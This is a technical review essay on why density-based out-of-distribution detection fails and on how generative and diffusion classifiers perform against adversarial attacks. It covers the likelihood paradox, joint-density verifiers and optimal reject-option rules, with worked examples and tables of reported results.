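A density is probability per unit of volume, so it changes when we measure volume differently. Suppose the stored value x of a pixel is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Squaring x roughly converts it into a light intensity. This moves values near 0 closer together and values near 1 further apart, so the new density is 1/(2x), which is 5 at x = 0.1 and 0.56 at x = 0.9. If an image has 3,072 independent pixel values of this kind, a uniformly dark picture at x = 0.1 now has a log-density 6,750 nats above that of a uniformly bright one at x = 0.9, although the two were equal before the change and neither picture has become more common.

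In general, an invertible change of coordinates f divides the density at x by |det J(x)|, the factor by which f stretches volume there. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that whether something is an anomaly shouldn't depend on such a choice, at least given unlimited data. They then show how badly density tests violate this principle:

- One can transform almost any continuous distribution into a uniform one on a cube. Every point then has the same density, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can reject anything.
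- By stretching a single coordinate, one can make the density at each point equal to almost any positive score one likes, including one that reverses the original ranking.
- One can even leave the overall distribution unchanged, say a bell curve before and after, while an ordinary point and an outlier exchange densities.

They also give an example with colours. Nearly all the pixels in an image are shades of black, and about one in a thousand is white. The blacks are spread over a thousand times as much colour space as the whites, so both have the same density. Most people would pick out the white pixels as anomalies, but density and typicality tests flag only one particular shade of dark grey.

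Le Lan and Dinh conclude that density-based detection relies on an unstated assumption about the coordinates, and that even a perfect estimate of p(x) can't replace that assumption. Their constructions are deliberately awkward, and they concede that people rarely design inputs to mislead a detector in this way. I still find the conclusion convincing for images, because camera settings, file formats and downsampling all affect the coordinates, and nobody chose these to make low density match our idea of an unusual picture.

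One objection is that the paradox is an estimation error, because the true density of CIFAR-10 might be exactly zero for an image of a house number. Bomatter and colleagues attribute this view to Zhang and colleagues (2021). Le Lan and Dinh reply that even the slightest Gaussian noise in the data makes the density positive everywhere.

### What detection needs to know

The ratio of two densities doesn't have this problem, since a change of coordinates divides both by the same factor. Li and colleagues arrive at a ratio by asking what a detector should compute. The probability that an input is OOD, given x, increases with the density ratio

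g(x) = p(x|OOD) / p(x),

which is also the optimal score for separating the two groups. A generative model of the training data estimates only the denominator, and the denominator alone tells us nothing about the ratio.

In their example, ordinary inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and outliers follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The inputs −2 and 2 have the same p(x), so a threshold on p(x) has to treat them alike. But g(x) is e^(2x−2), which is 0.0025 at −2 and 7.4 at 2.

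Li and colleagues then fit a model with a standard deviation of 1 and an adjustable centre μ. The correct value, μ = 0, gives an AUROC of 0.855. As μ moves towards minus infinity, the model describes the data increasingly badly, but its likelihoods come to rank inputs from left to right, exactly as g(x) does, and the AUROC approaches 0.921. This works only because the outliers are on the right. If they were centred on −2, the AUROC would approach 0.079. The example shows that the best-fitting model needn't be the best detector.

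The same thing happened with real data. Li and colleagues fitted one Gaussian per class to the internal features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using a covariance matrix estimated from the data. They then moved this matrix step by step towards the identity matrix, which does not reflect how the features vary. The fit to ordinary ImageNet images got worse, but detection of images from unfamiliar classes improved at every step. They also trained flows of several sizes on CelebA. The worst-fitting flows were poor at detecting CIFAR-10 images, but beyond a certain point a better fit made detection worse.

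Newer generative models have the same problem. The Diffusion Transformer, trained on ImageNet, produces realistic images. Its training loss, a stand-in for the likelihood, worked reasonably well as an OOD score on iNaturalist's photographs of plants and animals but failed badly on close-up photographs of textures. The model often reconstructed noisy textures accurately, even though it had never trained on that dataset.

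Li and colleagues add that a good density model records distinctions a detector should ignore. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If the model learns the frequency of each breed, a typical dog will look about 100 times as unusual as any cat. To detect other animals, we would want only the frequencies of "dog" and "cat". But the right level of detail depends on what the user counts as OOD, which can't be determined from the training data.

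### Likelihood ratios and local dimension

One response is to estimate the missing density, p(x|OOD). Ren and colleagues (2019) train a second, "background" model on perturbed versions of the training images and divide the first model's likelihood by the second's, which should cancel the pixel statistics that most images share. Another version replaces the background model with the size of the compressed image file. Both methods rely on a guess at p(x|OOD), so the quality of their scores depends on how accurate that guess is.

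Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, keep the single model but add a second measurement. They start from the fact that models that assign high likelihoods to SVHN images never generate house numbers. This is possible because probability is density times volume, so a region with very high density but almost no volume can have almost no probability.

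A cluster of ordinary data might be shaped like a thin sheet, 1 unit wide in two directions and 0.0001 thick. A second cluster might be a thread, 1 unit long and 0.0001 thick in the other two directions, with a thousandth of the data. The thread is still ten times as dense as the sheet. Its local intrinsic dimension distinguishes it from the sheet. This is the number of directions in which one can move from a point and stay within the data, which is one for the thread and two for the sheet. Simple images would similarly lie in regions of lower dimension than complex ones.

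For a flow, Kamkari and colleagues estimate this dimension by counting the directions in which the flow stretches space by more than a threshold, which they set using the training data. They accept an image only if both its likelihood and its local dimension are high. The table compares this method with others on models trained on CIFAR-10.

| Study | Score | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
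| Kamkari and colleagues | Likelihood | 0.063 | 0.391 |
| | Likelihood ratio | 0.299 | 0.396 |
| | Likelihood and local dimension | 0.936 | 0.655 |
| Bomatter and colleagues | Likelihood | 0.105 | 0.496 |
| | Typicality | 0.790 | 0.421 |
| | Test of the noise | 0.946 | 0.671 |
| Kim and Yoon | Likelihood | 0.026 | 0.635 |
| | Likelihood ratio | 0.851 | 0.702 |
| | Likelihood after adding noise | 0.992 | 0.983 |
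| | Similarity to training images | 0.995 | 0.989 |

The likelihood ratio did much better in one study than in the other, but in both it failed on cases that the plain likelihood had handled well. Kamkari and colleagues found that it lowered the AUROC from 0.987 to 0.302 for a flow trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10. Kim and Yoon found that it lowered the AUROC from 0.979 to 0.087 when MNIST was the training set and FashionMNIST supplied the outliers. A background model that suits simple outliers apparently works poorly for complex ones.

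Adding the local dimension didn't cause such losses. The reported AUROC is somewhat optimistic, though, because it uses the best pair of thresholds for each false-alarm rate, and finding that pair requires OOD examples. According to Bomatter and colleagues, calculating the local dimension requires too much computation for modern flows.

### Results from 2026

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) points out that likelihood ratios, typicality and similar fixes all reduce an image to one or a few numbers derived from its likelihood. Bomatter and colleagues use more of the information in a flow by running it backwards to turn an image into 3,072 noise values, which should look like independent draws from a standard bell curve. One test checks the shape of the values' distribution, and another checks whether the values are correlated. The image's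 score is the result that is more extreme relative to ordinary validation images.

This raised the AUROC to 0.946 against SVHN but only to 0.671 against CelebA. Plain backgrounds also remain a problem because the flow doesn't turn them into proper noise, even in CIFAR-10 images. Le Lan and Dinh's argument also applies here, since many transformations turn the same data into a bell curve but can differ in which images they turn into unusual noise.

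Kim and Yoon have the highest figures in the table. They add random noise to each input before computing its likelihood, with more noise for inputs that look less like the training images. The noise raises the entropy of the outliers, the term in their identity that caused the problem. But they measure resemblance with a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, and this similarity score alone matched or beat the full method on nine of ten dataset pairs. Giving the flow only the noise, without the image, worked about equally well. So the success against SVHN comes mostly from the ResNet's features, and the flow's density of the image contributes little.

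High scores can also result from how researchers prepare the images. Bomatter and colleagues cite a detector whose AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA fell from 0.999 to 0.502 when its developers shrank the larger images instead of enlarging the smaller ones. Enlarging had blurred the smaller images, and the detector had responded to the blur.

### The same problem in a joint test

The log joint density of an image and its predicted label ŷ is log p(x) plus log p(ŷ|x), so it inherits the problems of log p(x). In the Glow model of 2018, log p(x) is 2,290 nats higher for the average house-number image than for the average CIFAR-10 image. To cancel that difference, the posterior of the predicted label would have to be about 10⁻⁹⁹⁵. If the label comes from a generative classifier with ten classes, the second term can't fall below −2.3 nats, so it can offset almost none of the difference. A separate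 classifier could pick a label with a much lower posterior, but it isn't guaranteed to.

Switching to the class-conditional likelihood p(x|y) doesn't help. The marginal density p(x) is the average of p(x|y) over the classes, weighted by their frequency, so at least one class must have a likelihood as high as p(x). If p(x) is far too high for an image of a house number, p(x|y) is also too high for some class, and a label set built from these likelihoods won't be empty. This makes the success of Che and colleagues' Glow verifier on SVHN even more puzzling.

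The coordinates matter as well. The posterior p(ŷ|x) stays the same under any invertible change of coordinates, but log p(x) doesn't, so squaring the pixel values could reverse a joint test's decision about a prediction. Subtracting the log-density of a background model, b(x), would remove this dependence:

log p(x, ŷ) − log b(x) = log [p(x) / b(x)] + log p(ŷ|x).

Both terms on the right are now independent of the coordinates. But the developer has to choose b(x) without knowing what the outliers will look like.

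## Why the label barely changes an image's likelihood

A joint test should reject a deer photograph labelled "truck" because the pair is improbable. This works only if the wrong label lowers the image's log-likelihood by more than the log-likelihood varies between ordinary photographs. Fetaya and colleagues argue that it usually doesn't, even in a generative classifier that is accurate and very confident.

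### How far the correct label leads

Suppose there are C equally frequent classes. A generative classifier gives the correct label a posterior of at least 1 − δ if the image's log-likelihood under that label exceeds its log-likelihood under every other label by

log C + log((1 − δ) / δ).

For ten classes and a posterior of 99.999%, this is 2.3 + 11.5, or 13.8 nats. (The paper gives about 6, which matches the same formula in base-10 logarithms.)

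A CIFAR-10 image has a log-likelihood of about −7,500 nats under the versions of Glow that Fetaya and colleagues trained. This value varies so much between images that 21.4% of real test images fall below their detection threshold, which is about 1,000 nats below the average. If the values follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is roughly 1,250 nats. If a wrong label lowers the log-likelihood by 13.8 nats, the log-likelihood would then separate wrong predictions from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.503, where 0.5 is chance.

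The formula doesn't limit how large the lead can be. Under the true distribution, the label "truck" might lower a deer photograph's log-likelihood by hundreds of nats. But a classifier can be accurate without such a large lead, and Fetaya and colleagues didn't find one in theirs. They computed each test image's likelihood given its correct label and given the most likely wrong label, and the gap was much smaller than the variation between images. The most likely wrong label, such as "horse" for a deer, is hard to tell from the correct one, but many of a classifier's ordinary mistakes are of this kind.

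### Adding 3,000 irrelevant dimensions

The same thing happens with exact densities. Take the two bell curves from the earlier example, centred on −1.5 and 1.5, and add 3,000 coordinates that follow a standard bell curve in both classes. These coordinates contain no information about the label. The table compares correctly labelled inputs with inputs that have the other class's label. (The calculation is not from Fetaya and colleagues' paper.)

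| | One coordinate | With 3,000 more |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of a wrong label | 4.5 nats | 4.5 nats |
| Standard deviation for correctly labelled inputs | 0.7 nats | 39 nats |
| AUROC, correct against wrong labels | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| Wrong labels rejected, with 5% false alarms | 85% | 6% |

The posterior doesn't depend on the extra coordinates, so the best possible classifier still errs on 6.7% of inputs. Only the joint test fails. To reject 95% of the wrong labels with 5% false alarms, it would need an average gap of about 127 nats, or odds of 10⁵⁵ to 1 in favour of the correct label.

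### Why training neglects the label

Generative models usually learn by maximum likelihood, which minimises the average of −log p(x, y). Fetaya and colleagues split this loss into two parts:

E[−log p(x, y)] = E[−log p(x)] + E[−log p(y|x)].

The second term is 2.3 nats for a model that gives all ten classes a posterior of 10% whatever the image, and zero for a perfect classifier. Learning to predict the label perfectly therefore lowers a loss of about 7,500 nats by at most 2.3. A confident mistake can add any amount to the loss, so when the label is uncertain, spreading probability over several classes gives a lower loss on average. Once the posterior of the correct label reaches 99.999%, complete certainty would lower the loss by only another 0.00001 nats. A joint test might need a gap of 100 nats or more between the correct label and the others, but widening the gap that far would barely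 reduce the training loss.

Their Glow model had one bell curve per class in its noise space. When trained for likelihood alone, it classified only 56.8% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Giving the posterior much more weight in the loss raised this to 83.2%, and a version that reserved a few hidden dimensions for the label reached 84.0%. Both changes lowered the log-likelihood by 130 to 150 nats per image. The trade-off was larger for PixelCNN++, whose accuracy rose from 25.5% to 85.8% while its log-likelihood fell by about 620 nats.

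### A nearly perfect model with undetectable errors

Fetaya and colleagues also asked whether a sufficiently good model would guarantee detection. Their counterexample is the ball and shells described earlier, in which an attacker moves a point slightly inwards and the model gives it both a wrong label and a higher density. Write U(a, b) for a uniform distribution between radii a and b. The two classes are equally frequent, and the data follow

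p(x|0) = λ₁ U(0, 1) + (1 − λ₁) U(1, 1 + Δ),

p(x|1) = λ₂ U(0, 1) + (1 − λ₂) U(2, 3).

The model q matches class 1 exactly but replaces class 0 with U(0, 1 + Δ).

They measure the distance between model and data by the Kullback-Leibler divergence in both directions. KL(q ‖ p) is at most −log(1 − λ₁), and KL(p ‖ q) is at most λ₁ d log(1 + Δ), where d is the number of dimensions. Both are small if λ₁ is small enough. But the model still predicts class 1 in the ball with near certainty if λ₂ is much larger than (1 + Δ)⁻ᵈ, and this prediction is wrong if λ₁ is much larger than λ₂. As d grows, (1 + Δ)⁻ᵈ shrinks exponentially, while the limit on λ₁ that keeps both divergences small shrinks only in proportion to 1/d. In enough dimensions, all the conditions can hold together, however close the model has to be to the data and however small the attacker's change.

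In the earlier case with 500 dimensions, Δ was 0.1, λ₁ a thousandth and λ₂ a millionth. The two divergences are then about 0.0005 and 0.02 nats, so the model is extremely close to the truth. Yet moving a point from the thin shell into the ball raises the model's log-density by about 34 nats, so no test that looks for low density can detect the change. (The formal proposition guarantees such an attack for more than a third of inputs, and the accompanying text gives the figure as about half.)

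This rules out a general theorem that closeness to the data, measured by these divergences, makes confident errors detectable, but it doesn't show that most accurate models have this weakness. Fetaya and colleagues note that the construction depends on the geometry of the data, and they leave open whether the model or the data causes the weakness.

The result also concerns tests that reject only low densities. In the 500-dimensional case, the log-density given class 1 is about 535 nats higher for points in the ball than for ordinary members of class 1. A test that also rejected unusually high densities for the predicted class would catch this attack, but a different construction might evade that test too.

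### Attacks on digits and photographs

Fetaya and colleagues then attacked their Glow classifiers with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses the model's gradients, and the boundary attack, which uses only its decisions. They ran each attack against the classifier alone and against the classifier and the density threshold together. The table gives the percentage of attacks that caused a wrong label and passed the threshold, as a range over two versions of the model.

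| Data and attack | Aimed at the classifier | Aimed at both |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | 0–1 | 14–17 |
| MNIST, boundary | 36–43 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 0 | 3–6 |
| CIFAR-10, boundary | 67–72 | 100 |

The CIFAR-10 attacks could change an image only very slightly, by the equivalent of about 0.6 of a brightness step in every value. The boundary attack still succeeded every time, even though the threshold was strict enough to reject a fifth of real images.

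The zero for MNIST is less reassuring than it looks, because the boundary attack did better when it ignored the detector. The version aimed at both the classifier and the detector was a poor attack on this model, and a real attacker could use the one that ignores the detector instead.

The choice of attack also matters a lot, since someone who had tried only the Carlini-Wagner attack would have concluded that the CIFAR-10 detector worked very well. Fetaya and colleagues criticize Li, Bradshaw and Sharma's deep Bayes experiments for leaving out the boundary attack.

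### Blending two images

To find out why the photographs were so much easier to attack, Fetaya and colleagues took two correctly classified images x₀ and x₁ from different classes and blended them pixel by pixel into (1 − α)x₀ + αx₁, with α between 0 and 1. The halfway blend of a deer and a truck shows both faintly, and a good density model should assign it a low probability.

On MNIST, the likelihood fell between the endpoints, as did the model's confidence in both labels. Every blend passed the detection threshold for only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs. On CIFAR-10, 100% of the blends from 1,179 pairs passed, compared with 78.6% of real test images. These blends were on average slightly more probable than the photographs they came from, and the predicted label changed smoothly from one class to the other.

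The likelihood paradox probably explains part of this. Averaging two unrelated photographs reduces contrast, and moving pixel values towards mid-grey raises an image's likelihood under Glow. Whatever the cause, the model has no low-density gap between its classes, so an attacker can move from one class to another without crossing the threshold.

### Digits on photographic backgrounds

MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in many ways, so Fetaya and colleagues built a dataset that combines them. They replaced the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with shrunken greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. The digits are still easy to classify from the same pixels, but the whole image is much harder to model. They also made versions with less background detail by blurring the photographs.

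| Dataset | Accuracy | Bits per value |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 1.10 |
| Digits, heavily blurred backgrounds | 99% | 1.67 |
| Digits, slightly blurred backgrounds | 99% | 3.30 |
| Digits, sharp backgrounds | 98% | 4.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 3.53 |

With sharp backgrounds, the blends behaved like those from CIFAR-10, even though the model still labelled 98% of the digits correctly. Poor accuracy therefore can't be the main reason for the failure on photographs.

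Fetaya and colleagues argue that the label barely changes an image's likelihood because images vary in ways that have nothing to do with the class. Once we know that an MNIST image shows a 3, we can predict most of its pixels fairly well from the average 3. But knowing that a photograph shows a cat tells us little about the cat's position, its pose or the room behind it. The backgrounds act like the 3,000 extra coordinates in the two-class example.

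### Can a verifier still notice the label?

With most generative models, an image's likelihood depends almost entirely on the background and fine texture, so changing the label has little effect. Che and colleagues instead write that the likelihood of an altered image under its wrong label "can be very easily verified to be small", which would be plausible if only the object in the picture counted.

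Their verifier nevertheless detected adversarial examples very well. It may do so without using the label. Fetaya and colleagues' Glow detector used only the marginal density and still caught nearly all Carlini-Wagner attacks aimed at the classifier alone. Che and colleagues' own results for OOD inputs also support this explanation. They warn that autoregressive models may ignore the label, but the PixelCNN version of their verifier did almost as well on SVHN as the autoencoder version.

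Alternatively, their autoencoder may really be different. Its wide bell curves compress the variation between images, so the log-likelihoods of ordinary photographs may differ by tens of nats instead of a thousand. If the mutual-information penalty makes the decoder generate a truck whenever the label is "truck", the mismatch with the deer could lower the log-likelihood by about 60 nats, enough to be noticeable.

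If this explanation is right, the verifier should be a good classifier by itself. If the correct label scores higher than any particular wrong label on 99% of images, then choosing the highest-scoring of ten labels would be right at least 91% of the time. One could test this by measuring the verifier's accuracy, which Che and colleagues don't report. The autoencoders that Li, Bradshaw and Sharma used as classifiers stayed below 50% on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, although they had no such penalty. Unless the penalty makes an enormous difference, the verifier probably detects most attacks by something other than the label.

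### Comparing labels on the same image

The background of a photograph affects its likelihood by nearly the same amount whichever label we try. Subtracting one label's log-likelihood from another's therefore removes most of the variation that hides a wrong label. In the two-class example,

log p(x|right) − log p(x|left) = 3x₁,

where x₁ is the one informative coordinate. The other 3,000 cancel exactly. If we use the predicted label's lead over the other label as the score, the AUROC is 0.98, compared with 0.53 for the joint density. Every generative classifier makes this comparison when it chooses a label, which is how Fetaya and colleagues' Glow model could be 84% accurate although a wrong label barely changed its likelihoods.

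But the comparison doesn't by itself protect against attacks. *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues, 2021) used a type of diffusion model whose likelihoods can be computed directly. The model labelled 95.0% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, about as many as an ordinary network, and its likelihoods were much better than Glow's, so a model can have both high accuracy and high likelihoods.

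Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the blending experiment on 500 pairs of images with an improved density model. This time the blends were less probable than the originals, which removed a symptom that Fetaya and colleagues had identified. But the classifier was no harder to fool, and gradient attacks succeeded on all 216 images tested. Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that the high likelihood of blends could not explain the lack of robustness.

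### Diffusion classifiers

Most later work avoids computing the exact likelihood. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes the usual procedure. The classifier adds random noise to the image and uses a diffusion model to predict that noise, once for each possible label. It repeats this with several noise samples and chooses the label with the smallest average error. The average error stands in for −log p(x|y) because it comes from a bound on the likelihood.

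Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, turned these errors into a posterior. If L_y is the weighted average error for label y and all classes are equally frequent,

p(y|x) ≈ exp(−L_y) / Σ_c exp(−L_c).

They first considered an ideal diffusion model with the smallest possible error on a fixed set of images. A classifier built from it picks the class whose images are closest to the input, and it resisted every attack. But the fixed set included the test images, which makes this result less impressive, because an altered test image is still very close to its original.

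The classifier built from an actual diffusion model did much worse. Its errors on adversarial examples were far larger than the ideal model's, so either its density was inaccurate or the bound was loose. Chen and colleagues therefore added a step before classification that changes each pixel value by up to 8 brightness levels to make the image more probable under the model, without using a label. PixelDefend did much the same with a PixelCNN, but here the diffusion model also chooses the label.

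The table gives their results on 512 CIFAR-10 images. Robust accuracy is the share of images that still get the correct label under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, with changes of up to 8 brightness steps. The exact likelihood row shows Zimmermann and colleagues' model.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact likelihood | 95.0% | 0% | 15.78 |
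| Plain diffusion classifier | 93.6% | 35.9% | 9.76 |
| With the added step, faster network | 89.9% | 75.7% | 1.43 |
| Ordinary network trained on adversarial examples | 93.4% | 70.9% | 0.01 |

The full method also did better against an attack that shifts the positions of pixels slightly. It labelled 89.5% of those images correctly, compared with 2.9% for the adversarially trained network, which had learned only from changes to brightness. On 128 images from CIFAR-100, the full method's robust accuracy was 53.1%, compared with 42.7% for the best competing method. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, it led by less than two percentage points, or fewer than five of the 256 images.

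### Where the robustness comes from

Chen and colleagues found support for Fetaya and colleagues' argument while trying to make a diffusion classifier faster. A plain diffusion classifier runs its network separately for every label. Chen and colleagues changed the last layer so that it predicted the noise for all ten labels at once, then trained this version in the usual way. Its training and validation losses were almost identical to the original's, and so was the quality of the images it generated. But its accuracy was only 60%, because its noise predictions for the ten labels were nearly the same. A model can therefore largely ignore the label and still fit the images about as well as one that uses it.

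Chen and colleagues then trained the same network to classify directly, through its noise predictions. It classified 82.5% of test images correctly, but its robust accuracy was zero. They suspect that a network has to learn to remove noise to find features that are hard to attack. In the end they trained the fast version to copy the original model's predictions for every label. They say this preserved robustness, though the slow version of the full method had a robust accuracy of 80.1%, more than four points higher than the fast version's.

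The figures depend on how strong the attacks were. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of diffusion-based defences because it didn't get useful gradients. Chen and colleagues attacked an earlier defence that cleans the image with a diffusion model before an ordinary network classifies it. With better gradients, they lowered its robust accuracy from 71.3% to 44.5%.

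They tested their own method for the same fault. An attack with exact gradients needed so much memory that they could run it only on a simplified version, where it lowered robust accuracy to 69.5%, compared with 69.9% for their standard attack. Another attack, which also tried to make the altered image more probable, did no better than the standard one. These tests are more serious than attacking the classifier alone, but they can't rule out a stronger attack.

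In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) replaced such tests with a proof for small changes. Because a diffusion classifier averages over noisy copies of the image, its output can't change abruptly. They classified thousands of noisy copies of each image and used the vote to calculate a distance within which no attack can change the label. On CIFAR-10, 70.7% of images were correctly labelled and had a guaranteed distance of at least 0.5, equivalent to changing every value by about 2.3 brightness steps. The 8-step attacks above can move an image more than three times as far, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

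The proof also requires a lot of computation. With 10,000 noisy copies, 1,000 noise levels and ten labels, each image requires about 100 million runs of the network, and the paper gives a figure ten times higher. Some of the paper's methods for reducing computation also work for ordinary diffusion classifiers. Adding the same noise to the image for every label cancels the differences between random noises, along with the background. With this change, eight noise levels were enough to preserve accuracy on CIFAR-10.

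### Successors in 2025 and 2026

*Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (Chen, Inouye and Gao, 2025) replaces the diffusion model with an autoregressive one. The autoregressive model turns an image into 680 symbols, starting with a coarse outline and adding detail, and computes their probability given a label in one run. The first 55 symbols are enough to discard most wrong labels. On 100 ImageNet classes, the classifier needed 89 times less computation than a diffusion classifier and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. But it didn't have the same robustness to shifts in the data, so that robustness may come from diffusion models and not from generative classifiers in general.

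They also suspected that their model made too little use of the label, as Fetaya and colleagues had warned. To address this, they trained it further to raise the likelihood of each image under its correct label and lower it under wrong ones. This directly rewards the gap between the two likelihoods, which maximum likelihood training neglects. A verifier based on p(x|ŷ) might benefit from the same training, but the variation between images would still be an obstacle.

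Jiang and colleagues avoid testing every label separately by using an ordinary classifier's logits to define a joint density over images and labels. Their model, trained on clean, generated and adversarial images, had a robust accuracy of 66.1% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 4.3% for an earlier model of this type. Most of the improvement seems to come from the adversarial examples. In one version, training on them without modelling any density gave 63.0%, compared with 64.6% for the full method. Adding the density terms did stop training from collapsing.

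Generative classifiers have not replaced adversarial training. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), the competitive models on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, all use adversarial training. The paper's own method uses diffusion models only during training, so the finished classifier is no slower than an ordinary one. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) notes that research on diffusion classifiers has focused on accuracy, with little study of their systematic failures.

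### What the comparison removes

Comparing labels on one image also removes information useful for detection, because p(x) is part of what cancels. In the two-class example, the score depends only on the informative coordinate. An input whose other 3,000 coordinates all equal 5 is extremely improbable under both classes, but it gets the same score as an ordinary input with the same informative coordinate. Similarly, when a diffusion classifier is given a house number, one of its ten labels will still have the smallest error, possibly by a large margin.

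Detecting such inputs requires the likelihood itself. Chen and colleagues tried to separate clean CIFAR-10 images from corrupted ones using their diffusion model's exact likelihood and the bound on it. Both scores worked for some corruptions, such as blur and random noise, but were less reliable for fog and frost.

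## The optimal rule for rejecting a prediction

A verifier needs the input's density to detect an out-of-distribution input, such as a house number, and must compare labels to detect a doubtful one. If we know all the distributions and can assign a loss to each kind of error, decision theory determines how to combine the two kinds of information.

### One failure at a time

Suppose first that every input comes from the training distribution. A wrong label incurs a loss of 1 and a rejection incurs a loss of λ. The conditional risk r(x) is the probability that the predicted label ŷ is wrong, given x, so the expected loss from answering is r(x). Chow's rule is to reject whenever r(x) exceeds λ. Since r(x) = 1 − p(ŷ|x), this is a threshold on the true posterior of the predicted label. With λ = 0.3, the system answers only if the label has at least a 70% chance of being right. The rule doesn't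 depend on the marginal density p(x), so it accepts a rare input whose label is clear.

If the only aim is to reject outliers, the best score is the density ratio from before, g(x) = p_out(x) / p(x), where p_out is the density of the outliers. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a threshold on this ratio, which does not depend on the label, accepts the fewest outliers among all tests that reject the same share of ordinary inputs.

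### The combined rule

Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, and Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derived the best rule for a mixture of ordinary inputs and outliers. In Franc and colleagues' version, a share π of the inputs are outliers, and there are four costs:

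- 1 for a wrong label on an ordinary input;
- λ for rejecting an ordinary input;
- a for answering an outlier;
- b for rejecting an outlier, which must be less than a.

At a given x, ordinary inputs have density (1 − π) p(x) and outliers have density π p_out(x). Answering therefore costs (1 − π) p(x) r(x) + π p_out(x) a, and rejecting costs (1 − π) p(x) λ + π p_out(x) b. Dividing by (1 − π) p(x) and rearranging gives the rule. Reject if

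r(x) + μ g(x) > λ, where μ = (a − b) π / (1 − π).

The factor μ grows as outliers become more common or more harmful to answer. If there are no outliers, μ is zero and the rule reduces to Chow's rule. Narasimhan and colleagues write the penalties differently but get a rule of the same form.

Penalties like these are hard to set in practice, so Franc and colleagues also consider a developer who sets targets instead, such as accepting at least 80% of ordinary inputs and at most 10% of outliers. Within those targets, the developer wants the fewest errors among the accepted ordinary inputs. The best score is again r(x) + μ g(x), and the targets determine μ and λ.

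The rule doesn't require a good classifier. It compares the losses from accepting and rejecting separately at each x, taking the predicted label as given. If a network labels a deer "truck", r(x) is the true probability that "truck" is wrong, which is close to 1, so the rule rejects the prediction. Franc and colleagues prove the version with targets for any fixed classifier. This matters because a verifier should catch avoidable errors, which the best possible classifier never makes.

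### When a constant joint threshold is optimal

The combined rule uses two numbers, whereas a joint test uses only p(x, ŷ). We can find out when the two agree by rewriting the rule. (This derivation is not from either paper.)

Suppose the outliers have the same density u everywhere, so that g(x) = u / p(x). The conditional risk is r(x) = 1 − p(x, ŷ) / p(x). Substituting both and multiplying by p(x), the rule accepts a prediction if

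p(x, ŷ) ≥ μu + (1 − λ) p(x).

The required joint density rises with p(x) unless λ = 1, in which case it is constant. Setting λ = 1 means that rejecting an ordinary input is penalized as heavily as mislabelling it. Rejecting ordinary inputs then never reduces the expected penalty, however doubtful their labels are, so the threshold is needed only because of the outliers.

Suppose every rejection, including that of an outlier, incurs a loss of λ, and every answer to an outlier incurs a loss of 1. Then μ = (1 − λ) π / (1 − π), which is zero at λ = 1, so the rule accepts everything. For smaller λ, it accepts a prediction if p(x, ŷ) / p_test(x) is high enough, where p_test is the density of all inputs after deployment. Guan and Tibshirani's BCOPS estimates a similar ratio for its label sets.

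The assumption of uniform outliers also depends on the choice of coordinates. Without this assumption, μ p_out(x) replaces μu, and at λ = 1 the optimal score becomes p(x, ŷ) / p_out(x), which is the joint density with the background correction described earlier.

For photographs, log p(x) can vary by a thousand nats or more, so one of the two terms on the right is nearly always negligible. If p(x) is far below μu, the rule rejects the image whatever its label. If p(x) is far above μu, the rule requires a posterior of at least 1 − λ, as Chow's rule does. In effect, the system runs two tests in sequence, one for outliers and one for doubtful labels. No constant threshold on the joint density can replace the second test, because the joint density needed to pass it changes with p(x).

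### The rule in the two-class example

Take the two bell curves centred on −1.5 and 1.5 again. Suppose one input in ten is an outlier, and outliers are spread evenly from −50 to 50, so u = 0.01. Answering an outlier costs 1, rejecting it costs nothing, and rejecting an ordinary input costs λ = 0.3. Then μ is 0.11 and μu is 0.0011. The classifier has answered "right" every time:

| Input | r(x) | μ g(x) | Joint density | Required joint density | Combined rule |
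|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, x = 1.5 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.20 | 0.14 | accepts |
| OOD, x = 8 | almost 0 | 8 million | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0011 | rejects |
| Fooled, x = −1.5 | 0.989 | 0.005 | 0.0022 | 0.14 | rejects |
| Ambiguous, x = 0 | 0.50 | 0.008 | 0.065 | 0.092 | rejects |
| Unusual but clear, x = 3.1 | 0.0001 | 0.020 | 0.055 | 0.040 | accepts |

The rule rejects the ambiguous input at x = 0 and accepts the input at x = 3.1, even though the ambiguous input has a higher joint density. A constant threshold can't do this, because one just high enough to reject x = 0 also rejects x = 3.1, along with about 13% of all correctly labelled pairs.

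The difference is large even for the best possible classifier, which errs on 6.7% of ordinary inputs. The constant threshold rejects 6.7% of its predictions, nearly all for inputs above 3 or below −3, where the label is obvious. The error rate among the remaining predictions rises to 7.2%. The combined rule rejects 8.0%, mostly for inputs between −0.3 and 0.3, and the error rate among the rest falls to 3.9%.

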